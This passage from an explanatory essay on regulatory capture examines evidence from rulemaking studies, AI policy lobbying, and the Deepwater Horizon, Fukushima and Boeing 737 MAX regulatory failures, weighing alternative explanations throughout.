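Olson's argument suggests why favors to a single firm should be the most common kind. A law firm that gets a weak patent approved keeps most of the benefit, so it has a reason to reward the official who approved it. A lax rule benefits every firm in the industry, so each can leave it to the others to hire the official who wrote it. A very large firm might still gain enough from the rule to hire the official itself. The study of comments on draft rules doesn't settle the question, since it looks at what people do after leaving government.

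Tabakovic and Wollmann suspect that the problem is worse at many other agencies, because the difference in pay between examiners and patent practitioners is fairly small. That is plausible but hard to test, because their study depended on near-random assignment, and agencies that supervise banks or inspect factories generally choose who handles which firm. If an inspector finds few violations at a company that later hires her, she may have wanted the job, or her agency may have sent her to a company with little wrong.

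## Dependence on the industry for information and outlook

Regulators who never plan to work in an industry still have to learn about it, and the firms usually know the most. Regulators may therefore rely on the firms' figures, spend most of their meetings with the firms' representatives, or come to see the business as its managers do. A firm can gain influence in these ways without offering anyone money or a job.

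### Evidence that the firm supplies

In the Laffont–Tirole model, the agency hides what it finds. Agrell and Gautier use the term "soft capture" for a case in which the agency does no research of its own. The government pays a regulator to study a firm's costs but can't tell how accurate the study is or who did the work. The firm offers the regulator a less accurate study for free. If the regulator passes it on, he is paid without doing the research and the firm keeps more of its information rent, without either having to promise the other anything.

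Suppose a firm's costs are equally likely to be $2 or $3 a unit. A low-cost firm's rent is then $1 on every unit the government would buy from a high-cost one. To limit the rent, the government plans to buy only 3 million units from a high-cost firm if a study points to low costs, but 6.75 million if it points to high costs. (These quantities are best if the study is right 80 percent of the time and an extra unit is worth $10, less $1 for every million already bought.) If the regulator does that study himself, a low-cost firm expects a rent of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6.75 = $3.75 million. If he instead forwards the firm's own study, which is right only 60 percent of the time, the firm expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6.75 = $4.5 million.

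If the government discovered where the study came from, it would trust the study less and buy 5.5 or 6.33 million units, which would raise the firm's expected gain to about $5.8 million. The firm benefits because the government knows less, even if nobody deceives it.

The government also has to keep paying the regulator, even though the firm does the study. Any information the regulator gains reduces the firm's profit, so the firm offers a study only to keep the regulator from doing a better one. The better the regulator's own study would be, the more accurate the firm's has to be. A staff of capable analysts is therefore useful even if they rarely finish an analysis.

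The government can pay the regulator for accuracy, but this is expensive. The contract the firm eventually chooses reveals its true costs, so the government could pay a bonus only when the study proves right. Using the firm's study lowers the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points. If a proper study costs the regulator $100,000, the bonus must be at least $500,000 to make doing one worthwhile, and more if the firm responds by offering bribes. When the firm's study is nearly as good as the regulator's, the government is better off tolerating soft capture.

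Agrell and Gautier's main American example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety and has relied heavily on standards written by trade and professional associations. For a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used in making plastic, OSHA used an estimate from industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. Companies spent less than $280 million. In Sweden, the electricity regulator endorsed the industry's scheme for compensating customers after power cuts. When parliament later pressed for an independent rule, the regulator drew on the scheme's structure and amounts in its proposal.

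These cases fit the model, but they also have simpler explanations. The American agency's staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100 between 1971 and 2004 while the workforce it covered doubled, so it may have had too few people to do its own studies. The consultants may also have failed to foresee cheaper ways of complying. The same dependence appears on a larger scale in offshore drilling, where the industry wrote many of the standards, and in aviation, where manufacturers' employees do much of the aircraft certification work.

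### Who meets the officials and whose comments count

Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, points out that people who comment on an agency's draft rule can participate but have no right to influence the result. Courts may strike down a final rule that differs too much from the draft, so agencies try to settle the important questions before they publish anything. Talking to them is therefore most valuable before most people know that a rule is coming.

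Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied the period before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published drafts of 90 rules limiting toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting bribes and cozy relationships. Law students used the agency's logs to record who had contacted it, when and how. For each rule, the agency had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry in that period, 9 with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. It had another 86 written exchanges with companies through formal requests for information.

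Officials had practical reasons for these contacts. One told Coglianese that the EPA brought companies in early because it would otherwise write ridiculous rules: "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Another interviewee, who worked for a company, had spent about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and submitted it before the agency had started its own.

Industry's lead continued after the EPA published the drafts. Companies and their associations sent an average of 35 comments per rule, 81 percent of the total, while public interest groups sent an average of 2.4 and commented on fewer than half of the rules. The EPA made an average of 13 significant changes to each draft, and 83 percent of them weakened it. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

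The counts of contacts are more reliable than the measure of influence. The EPA did not have to log early contacts, so the records are incomplete, although former employees thought the gaps did not favor either side. The students sometimes disagreed about how to classify a change, and they could not tell large changes from small ones. Wagner and colleagues also consider whether the EPA wrote strict drafts because it expected to have to retreat, in which case a weakened rule might be close to what the agency had wanted.

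Banks had a similar advantage when regulators drafted the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' speculative trading. Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, cites a study of the 450 meetings that regulators held before publishing the draft. Financial institutions or their representatives accounted for 93.1 percent of them.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules that four agencies issued from 1994 to 2001, all of which had attracted little public attention. Businesses sent over 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups 6 percent. Final rules moved toward what business commenters wanted but not toward what other commenters wanted, and businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. An earlier, smaller study by Marissa Golden found that agencies resisted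 major changes and tended to side with whoever supported the draft rule.

Newer studies compare particular comments with the final text of rules. In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 25 corporate governance rules that the SEC completed between 2007 and 2023 and more than 6,600 letters about them. They used a language model to classify each letter's position. For each material change to a rule, they checked which letters the SEC had cited and whether the change went in the direction those letters had requested.

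More than 96 percent of letters from public companies favored management, for example by asking for less oversight of executives' decisions, compared with 22.9 percent of letters from institutional investors and 8.4 percent of those from individuals. Companies' letters received 69 percent more citations than academics' letters and led to more changes in the direction the companies wanted.

Stock prices also gave the researchers a way to measure harm, which most studies of capture lack. When the SEC made a pro-management change and cited a company's letter in support, that company's shares fell an average of 0.7 percent relative to the market in the three days around the rule's release. Shares of companies that had asked for such changes without this success rose about the same amount. Investors apparently thought the executives had gained at the shareholders' expense.

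Still, an agency can cite a letter that supports a decision it has already made. Du and colleagues think the price movements are evidence against this, because investors would have anticipated a change the SEC had already planned. But the SEC could have planned it without investors knowing. The companies' success may also have little to do with information. They can afford to challenge a rule in court, and the SEC may give way to avoid a lawsuit.

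Citations alone are weak evidence of influence. Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) matched 786,197 comments with individual obligations in EPA rules and found that most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. The EPA revised 62 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agency may have been correcting its own drafts or responding to conversations that never reached the public file.

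Wealth, as well as industry membership, affects influence over rules. Daniel Carpenter and others, in *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, examined more than 260,000 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment and were more successful in shifting the content of rules. Individuals often send the most comments, but Pierce dismisses nearly all of these as bumper-sticker slogans. *DOCKET* (2026), which used a language model to sort comments, found that nearly one in ten from individuals was technical. However, individuals wrote about so many different aspects of a rule that they diluted their influence. Organizing helps here too. Dwidar and Thomas cite research showing that agencies favor recommendations from diverse coalitions over those from business-dominated ones.

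### Seeing the business as its managers do

Regulators can also come to share an industry's view of the world. The law professor James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in a chapter on the financial crisis for Carpenter and Moss's book. He wrote that it can happen because officials tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, people whose wealth, education or success they admire, and people they know and meet often. Before 2008, bank regulators had all three reasons to take bankers' views seriously, and many of them shared the bankers' confidence that financial markets could largely regulate themselves.

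Cultural capture is hard to test. An official who agrees with bankers may have heard a good argument, learned the same economics at university or hoped for a job. To isolate cultural capture, a researcher would need to compare officials who have the same information and career prospects but different social ties to the industry.

Officials also shouldn't necessarily keep their distance from the industry. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models an industry that can spend money to shift an official's preferences. Some of this spending does only that, but some also produces useful information about the policy. If officials couldn't be persuaded this way, the industry would have less reason to produce the information, and the rules could be worse.

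Officials can also favor a firm without sharing its views, to avoid complaints. The economist Clare Leaver calls this "minimal squawk" behavior. Suppose a regulator judges correctly 80 percent of the time whether an electricity company's costs have fallen, but outsiders can't check her judgment. If she cuts the price every time she believes costs have fallen, one cut in five will be a mistake, and the company will protest and explain why. But if she wrongly leaves the price high, the company will keep quiet. A regulator who worries about reappointment can protect her reputation by being generous to the company, especially if she doubts her own ability.

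Leaver tested the idea on American state utility commissions. According to Agrell and Gautier, she found that commissioners with shorter terms, who face reappointment sooner, were less likely to open a price review after costs fell, and that firms earned more under them. States with short terms may differ in other ways that affect prices, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

Bank supervision offers a cleaner comparison because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so agencies don't choose which inspector sees which firm. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the ratings that the two sets of examiners gave the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Where state examiners were more lenient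 than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received in the financial crisis.

The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The difference seemed to come from state examiners' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from their smaller resources. That concern could be a form of shared outlook, because examiners who see a bank as vital to a town may hesitate to lower its rating. It could also be what the state's voters want. The bank failures suggest that the leniency did harm, but they don't show that banks caused the leniency.

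### Industry influence on AI policy

AI policy is a current example of these channels, because developers know far more about their models than most officials do. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discussed, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, and seven thought officials deferred to the industry because of its status. The experts worried most about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. These were a small group's views on what could happen and how, so they don't establish that capture had occurred.

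Since then, companies' requests have been better documented than their effects on policy. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that the federal government shield AI companies from a growing number of state bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

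The president's order gave companies much of what they had asked for. But Trump may have needed little persuading, since he had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day in office, before OpenAI made its proposal. People also disagree in good faith about whether a single national policy would serve the public better than many state laws.

The industry is divided over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes a patchwork of state rules. Officials therefore hear competing arguments, but AI companies or their investors help fund both sides.

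## Regulators that also promoted the industry: Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

An industry usually gains influence over an agency by lobbying, offering jobs or supplying information. It needs to do less of this if the government has also told the agency to help the industry grow, because the officials then have their own reasons to want more oil or electricity.

Suppose an agency sells drilling rights and also inspects the rigs, and a thorough inspection program would cut the chance of a $60 billion blowout from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. The program would prevent an average of $600 million a year in losses, but no account would record the savings. The chance of going ten years without a blowout is 90 percent with the program and 82 percent without it, so a director who neglects inspections will probably still leave office with a clean record. If the same staff could raise another $200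 million a year by approving permits faster, the extra revenue would show up in every budget. Revenue, which is easy to measure, then crowds out safety, because lapses in safety show up only in rare accidents.

All this can happen without any help from the industry, so an agency that neglected safety for decades because of its own mandate would not be captured under Carpenter and Moss's definition. But a double mandate also helps firms that do lobby, because they can present a complaint about a strict inspector as a complaint about lost output, which the agency's leaders already worry about.

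### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and enforced the safety rules. In 2008 companies bid a record $3.7 billion in one Gulf of Mexico lease sale, including $34 million for the block that contained BP's Macondo well. In its environmental assessments for the area, the department estimated that a large spill would most likely be 4,600 barrels.

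On April 20, 2010, gas surged up the Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well in July. The interior secretary broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) a month after the explosion, saying its three missions conflicted, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

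In January 2011, President Obama's National Commission on the spill traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and found that MMS had lacked the money, training and engineering experience to supervise them. The agency's budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater drilling was starting to grow quickly. Former directors told the Commission that royalty issues had taken up most of their time, at the expense of safety. The Commission also blamed Congress and a series of presidents, none of whom had overcome the industry's resistance to stronger oversight.

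*A New Horizon* (2010), from the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that 55 inspectors covered more than 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf, while five covered 23 in the Pacific. Fewer than 3 percent of inspections in the Gulf were unannounced, compared with 92 percent in the Pacific. Only 39 percent of the inspectors surveyed thought they had enough training, and some relied on company representatives to explain the technology on a platform. The New Orleans office, which handled Macondo, received 71 percent more applications to modify wells in 2009 than in 2005. The inspector general found no evidence that this workload had led to improper approvals, but thought tired engineers under pressure from operators were more likely to make mistakes.

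The Pacific office had the same double mandate as the Gulf offices, so the mandate alone can't explain the weak inspections in the Gulf. The Gulf had far more drilling, which meant more revenue to protect and more work for each inspector.

### Rules that the industry wrote or delayed

Many of the rules came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes technical standards for the oil industry and also lobbies for it. MMS had adopted at least 78 standards written by the industry, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency*. The Commission, as quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*, concluded that API's reliability in setting safety standards was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist". API replied in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*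 (2011) that it had been improving its standards since the 1920s and that government regulations referred to 80 of them. Most of the engineers who know the equipment best work for the industry, so any regulator would use some of their standards. But MMS had few experts of its own who could tell when a standard was too weak.

One example is blowout preventers, the stacks of valves on the seabed that should seal a well in an emergency. MMS halved how often companies had to test them after the industry argued that they were more reliable than the agency thought. Its engineers in the Gulf then went further and let some operators test one part, the blades that cut the drill pipe and close the well, every 14 days instead of every seven. The inspector general couldn't determine whether operators needed these exceptions or just found them convenient.

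The longest delay was over safety management. In 1991 MMS proposed requiring each company to identify the hazards of its own operations and show how it controlled them. Britain was adopting a similar approach after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988, and it also moved offshore safety out of its energy department. MMS instead decided to rely on a voluntary version produced by API. It proposed a limited requirement in 2009, over the industry's objections, and issued the final rule only in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

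The law professor Jacqueline Weaver cites the Commission's main evidence that differences in regulation matter. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, and the Commission thought regulation was the most likely reason. Many of the same companies operated in both places, which makes the comparison more convincing. But it can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the bodies enforcing them, because European countries had changed both.

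### Gifts and job offers

A month after the explosion, the inspector general released *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), an investigation of the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Inspectors there had accepted meals, hunting trips and entry to shooting contests from companies they regulated. One told a friend in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later denied ever doing a company a favor in return. The district manager said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and that many had known the companies' employees since childhood.

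The practice seems to have declined sharply after January 2007, when MMS fired Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Howard had accepted about $6,700 in trips and other gifts from Rowan, a drilling contractor. He then improperly ordered Rowan to salvage a sunken rig, apparently at the company's request. The order seemed important to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. This is the closest the investigators came to documenting a favor in exchange for gifts.

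In June 2008 another inspector began discussing a job with Island Operating, a company that ran platforms for their owners. Between October 2007 and May 2008 he had inspected its platforms 47 times and found 16 violations. After the talks began he inspected them four more times and found none, and in August he left to join the company. He should not have made those last four inspections, but the numbers are weak evidence of leniency. Even if each of the 16 violations came from a different inspection, about two-thirds of his earlier inspections were clean, so four clean ones in a row would happen by chance about one time in five.

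Two former directors of the agency went on to lead an offshore trade association, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Neither their moves nor the gifts in Lake Charles have a proven connection to Macondo. The agency's most notorious scandal, in which employees had sexual relationships with industry contacts, took place in a group that collected royalties and had no part in inspecting rigs.

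### Carrigan's case for political demand

Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, argues that MMS was following its political superiors. In *Reform in Real Time*, he counts the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Of the 77 hearings from 1982 to 1995, 22 dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Of the 41 from 1996 to 2009, only one did, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Every law on offshore oil that Congress passed between 1995 and 2009 aimed mainly to encourage exploration or collect more revenue. One, passed in 1995, waived royalties on new deepwater leases before the industry had the technology to drill there safely.

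Presidents of both parties also wanted more drilling. George W. Bush opened almost all federal waters to exploration in 2008, and Barack Obama announced an expansion less than three weeks before the explosion. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans said by almost four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth. By early 2010, growth was ahead by 15 percentage points. The spill reversed this only briefly, and a year later growth was ahead by 18 points.

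Carrigan had already questioned the usual diagnosis in *Captured by Disaster* (2014). According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, the chapter found that industry influence did affect MMS, but that voters and legislators also pushed the agency in the industry's direction and gave it aims that were hard to reconcile. He calls the misconduct "clearly wrong" in a passage quoted in Whitehouse and Leach's *Afterword* to the same book, and says that it can be associated with a captured agency.

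Carrigan's evidence explains why MMS leased so much of the Gulf better than it explains how the agency supervised the drilling. Gallup asked people to choose between the environment and growth, and someone who wanted more oil could still have wanted companies to test their blowout preventers every week. Oil companies also lobby Congress, so some of the political demand may have started with them. Carrigan acknowledges that the industry supported expansion, but a count of hearings can't show how much the industry contributed to Congress's enthusiasm.

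### How far the evidence of capture goes

The case for capture is strongest on the safety-management rule and the testing of blowout preventers. The public interest is fairly clear, because the spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion, and a rule that made such an accident even slightly less likely would have justified a large expense. The agency also retreated from its own proposal while the industry openly argued against it.

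One can reasonably infer that the industry's arguments caused the retreat, but an agency with a shrinking budget and no support in Congress might have chosen a voluntary program anyway. Nobody has shown that gifts or job offers affected the supervision of Macondo.

A fully independent regulator might also have missed what went wrong on the rig. Before leaving the well, the crew reduced the pressure inside it to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. They misread the result and decided the well was sealed. The Commission found that neither MMS nor the industry's standards required this test or explained how to interpret it. Better engineers at MMS might have written a rule on the test, but the gap seems to have been an oversight, since there is no sign that companies had opposed one. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that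 both regulators and companies had trusted blowout preventers despite numerous warnings. That could reflect the industry's influence on the regulators' outlook, but the companies were also risking their own crews and money by relying on the devices.

### Japan's nuclear regulators

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promoted nuclear power. From 2001 it also contained the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which inspected the plants. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office set safety guidelines.

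On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The emergency generators started, but within an hour a tsunami about 15 meters high flooded most of them. TEPCO had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters. The plant lost nearly all its electricity, a condition engineers call a station blackout. Without power, the cooling systems failed and the fuel in three reactors melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

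The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent commission with the power to demand documents. After interviewing more than 1,100 people, it reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its main findings concerned measures that the company and the regulators had put off:

- Since 2006 both NISA and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's grounds could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave it no specific instructions.
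- In 2006 NISA told power companies to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. TEPCO privately postponed finishing its check until 2016.
- In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission told power companies that they need not plan for a long station blackout. It then asked the companies themselves to write the justification.
- After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators made plants prepare to cool their reactors without normal power. NISA knew about these measures but did not pass them on to the companies.

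The power companies resisted new rules through their trade association because they feared the rules would interrupt operations and help people suing to close plants. The commission used the term "regulatory capture" and described a "reversal of the positions between the regulator and the regulated" (quoted on the website Edge). TEPCO had the technical knowledge, and the regulators asked what it would accept before they acted.

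In July 2002 a government earthquake panel warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the ocean trench off northeastern Japan. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate how such a tsunami would affect Fukushima. In an email that emerged in later lawsuits, a TEPCO employee wrote that he and his colleagues had resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA gave up.

TEPCO finally did the calculation in 2008 and found that water could reach 15.7 meters. Executives asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and built nothing in the meantime. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. In the Laffont–Tirole model the agency hides the findings, but here TEPCO hid them from NISA, which had not insisted on seeing them.

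### Culture, complacency and uncertain science

The Diet commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave another explanation in his preface to the English summary, calling the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blaming habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture lets the people who made the decisions escape responsibility. The Onagawa plant also counts against Kurokawa's explanation. It was closer to the center of the earthquake and met a tsunami about 13 meters high, but its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on ground almost 15 meters above the sea, and it shut down safely.

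James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, concluded in 2012 that the accident was preventable. They found that NISA was not independent of the industry or of the officials who promoted it. But they thought the most important cause might be that many nuclear professionals believed a severe accident was impossible. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency also named this belief as a major factor. Companies had helped spread it because they had to persuade towns to accept reactors. They seem to have believed it too, since an owner that expected to lose its plant would have had a strong reason to protect it.

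The science was also less settled than it looks now. The panel that issued the 2002 warning rated its confidence in the forecast as fairly low, and few seismologists expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because it did not consider the forecast reliable enough to require them to shut the plant.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence of industry action is stronger than in the American case. Documents show that companies pressed regulators to drop or delay specific measures, and that the regulators gave way. TEPCO admitted in October 2012 that it had feared stricter safety measures would alarm the public and encourage lawsuits. The public interest is also clear, at least for cheap precautions such as watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground.

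The role of the double mandate is harder to establish. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, decided to ignore long blackouts. Moving NISA out of the ministry might therefore have changed little if NISA had still depended on the companies for its technical knowledge.

It is also uncertain whether a stricter regulator would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to one, that the government was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to prepare for the forecast tsunami, the company would probably have built a sea wall mainly on the southeastern side of the site, and the much larger real tsunami would have come over from the east as well. The dissenting judge thought that TEPCO would also have had to make its buildings watertight, which could have saved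 the power supply.

The Tokai Daini plant, farther down the coast, supports the dissent. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate for its shoreline. The plant's owner responded by raising the wall around the seawater pumps that cooled its emergency generators from 4.9 to 6.1 meters, and finished most of the work in 2010. The tsunami reached about 5.4 meters at the plant. Water came in through a section that workers had not yet sealed and disabled one of the three pumps, but the other two kept running and the reactor cooled safely.

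## Inspection delegated to the manufacturer: the Boeing 737 MAX

Japan's nuclear regulators came to depend on the power companies for technical knowledge, and American law provides for such dependence in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every aircraft design before airlines can use it, and it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, critics blamed this arrangement and called it regulatory capture.

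### How delegation works

The FAA has relied on company engineers for more than 50 years, and its counterparts abroad do the same. The manufacturer knows its design best, and the government can't hire enough specialists to check everything. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that the FAA had spent 200,000 hours certifying that plane. In 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing had 24 engineers and was responsible for five Boeing models. A project the size of the 787 would occupy all 24 for more than four years.

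The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which its Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes how this delegation changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, and they reported regularly to a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. The agency now authorizes the company, and the company chooses and manages its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, more than 60 for every engineer in the FAA office that oversaw it.

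Each representative therefore had two principals. She signed on behalf of the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised her. Boeing managers also stood between the representatives and the agency, partly to limit the number of questions reaching the FAA's experts. An international panel that reviewed the MAX in 2019 found that Boeing let representatives contact the FAA only for technical help in understanding how to comply with a rule.

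The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. On the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated tasks included reviewing safety documents for a new piece of flight-control software.

### The software and what the FAA knew about it

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing responded by updating the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines were too large to fit under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher. When the nose was already high, engine thrust now tended to push it higher, which could make the wings lose lift. In one test maneuver the pilot's controls also went slack, although FAA rules require a smooth response. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes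 the nose down without a command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two, but the software used only one at a time, so a faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down in normal flight. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the test, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said that no rule required it to tell the agency.

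In 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. According to the minutes, emphasizing that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a representative agreed. Boeing later replied that its employees had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and had called it new. That may be true, but the international panel found that separate groups at the FAA received the information in fragments, so nobody there could easily see what the system might do.

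In March 2016, Boeing's managers made the most important change to MCAS, letting it operate at low speeds and move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that the software worked only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA staff who agreed did not know about the redesign. The agency's test pilots knew because they took part in the flights it affected, but they did not tell their colleagues. Boeing never repeated its analysis of what would happen if something failed after the redesign.

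Some representatives noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether a single bad sensor could set off MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, another raised concerns about faulty readings and about whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly. Colleagues concluded there was no real violation of a requirement, and the FAA did not hear of either concern. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later said he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

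Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract alone. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted a computer course instead, which it estimated would take about two hours. The agency certified the plane in March 2017.

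### The crashes

On October 28, 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS pushed its nose down. An extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely, but the captain did not record the power cut in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

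The FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to blame on missing information. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It also deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft of its emergency instructions to pilots. The FAA said it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane, and grounded it only after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

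### Capture, deception and confusion

The House report concluded that the crashes resulted partly from "regulatory capture". Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's account of MCAS relies largely on documents from Boeing and the FAA.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the agency had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA did not have a complete picture of Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. Its guidance also did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model. According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight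 Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources.

The best evidence of capture concerns other parts of the 737 MAX and another aircraft, the 787. In 1997 the FAA told Boeing that the protection of the 737's controls would have to be re-examined if the plane ever got new engines, because a broken engine could throw out fragments that cut the rudder cable. When the MAX got new engines, at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected that Boeing's design did not meet the rule. Managers approved it anyway. In February 2019 the FAA rejected Boeing's removal of copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. The company appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

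In both cases the agency moved toward the company's position against the advice of its own staff, and in the second it did so at the company's request. But Carpenter and Moss also want evidence of harm to the public, and the House report describes no accident caused by either design. Managers are allowed to overrule their engineers, and sometimes they are right to. Surveys suggest the problem was wider. In the FAA's aircraft certification division, 56 percent of those who answered a survey in 2019 and 2020 thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the agency's safety organization replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

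Industry also helped expand delegation. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with companies on its certification process. The committee that recommended expanding delegation had two chairs, a Boeing employee and Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA office that certified large airliners. Bahrami then worked for the industry's trade association before returning in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. Nobody has shown that his moves between the FAA and industry changed a decision about the MAX, and the FAA, which was short of engineers, had its own reasons to delegate.

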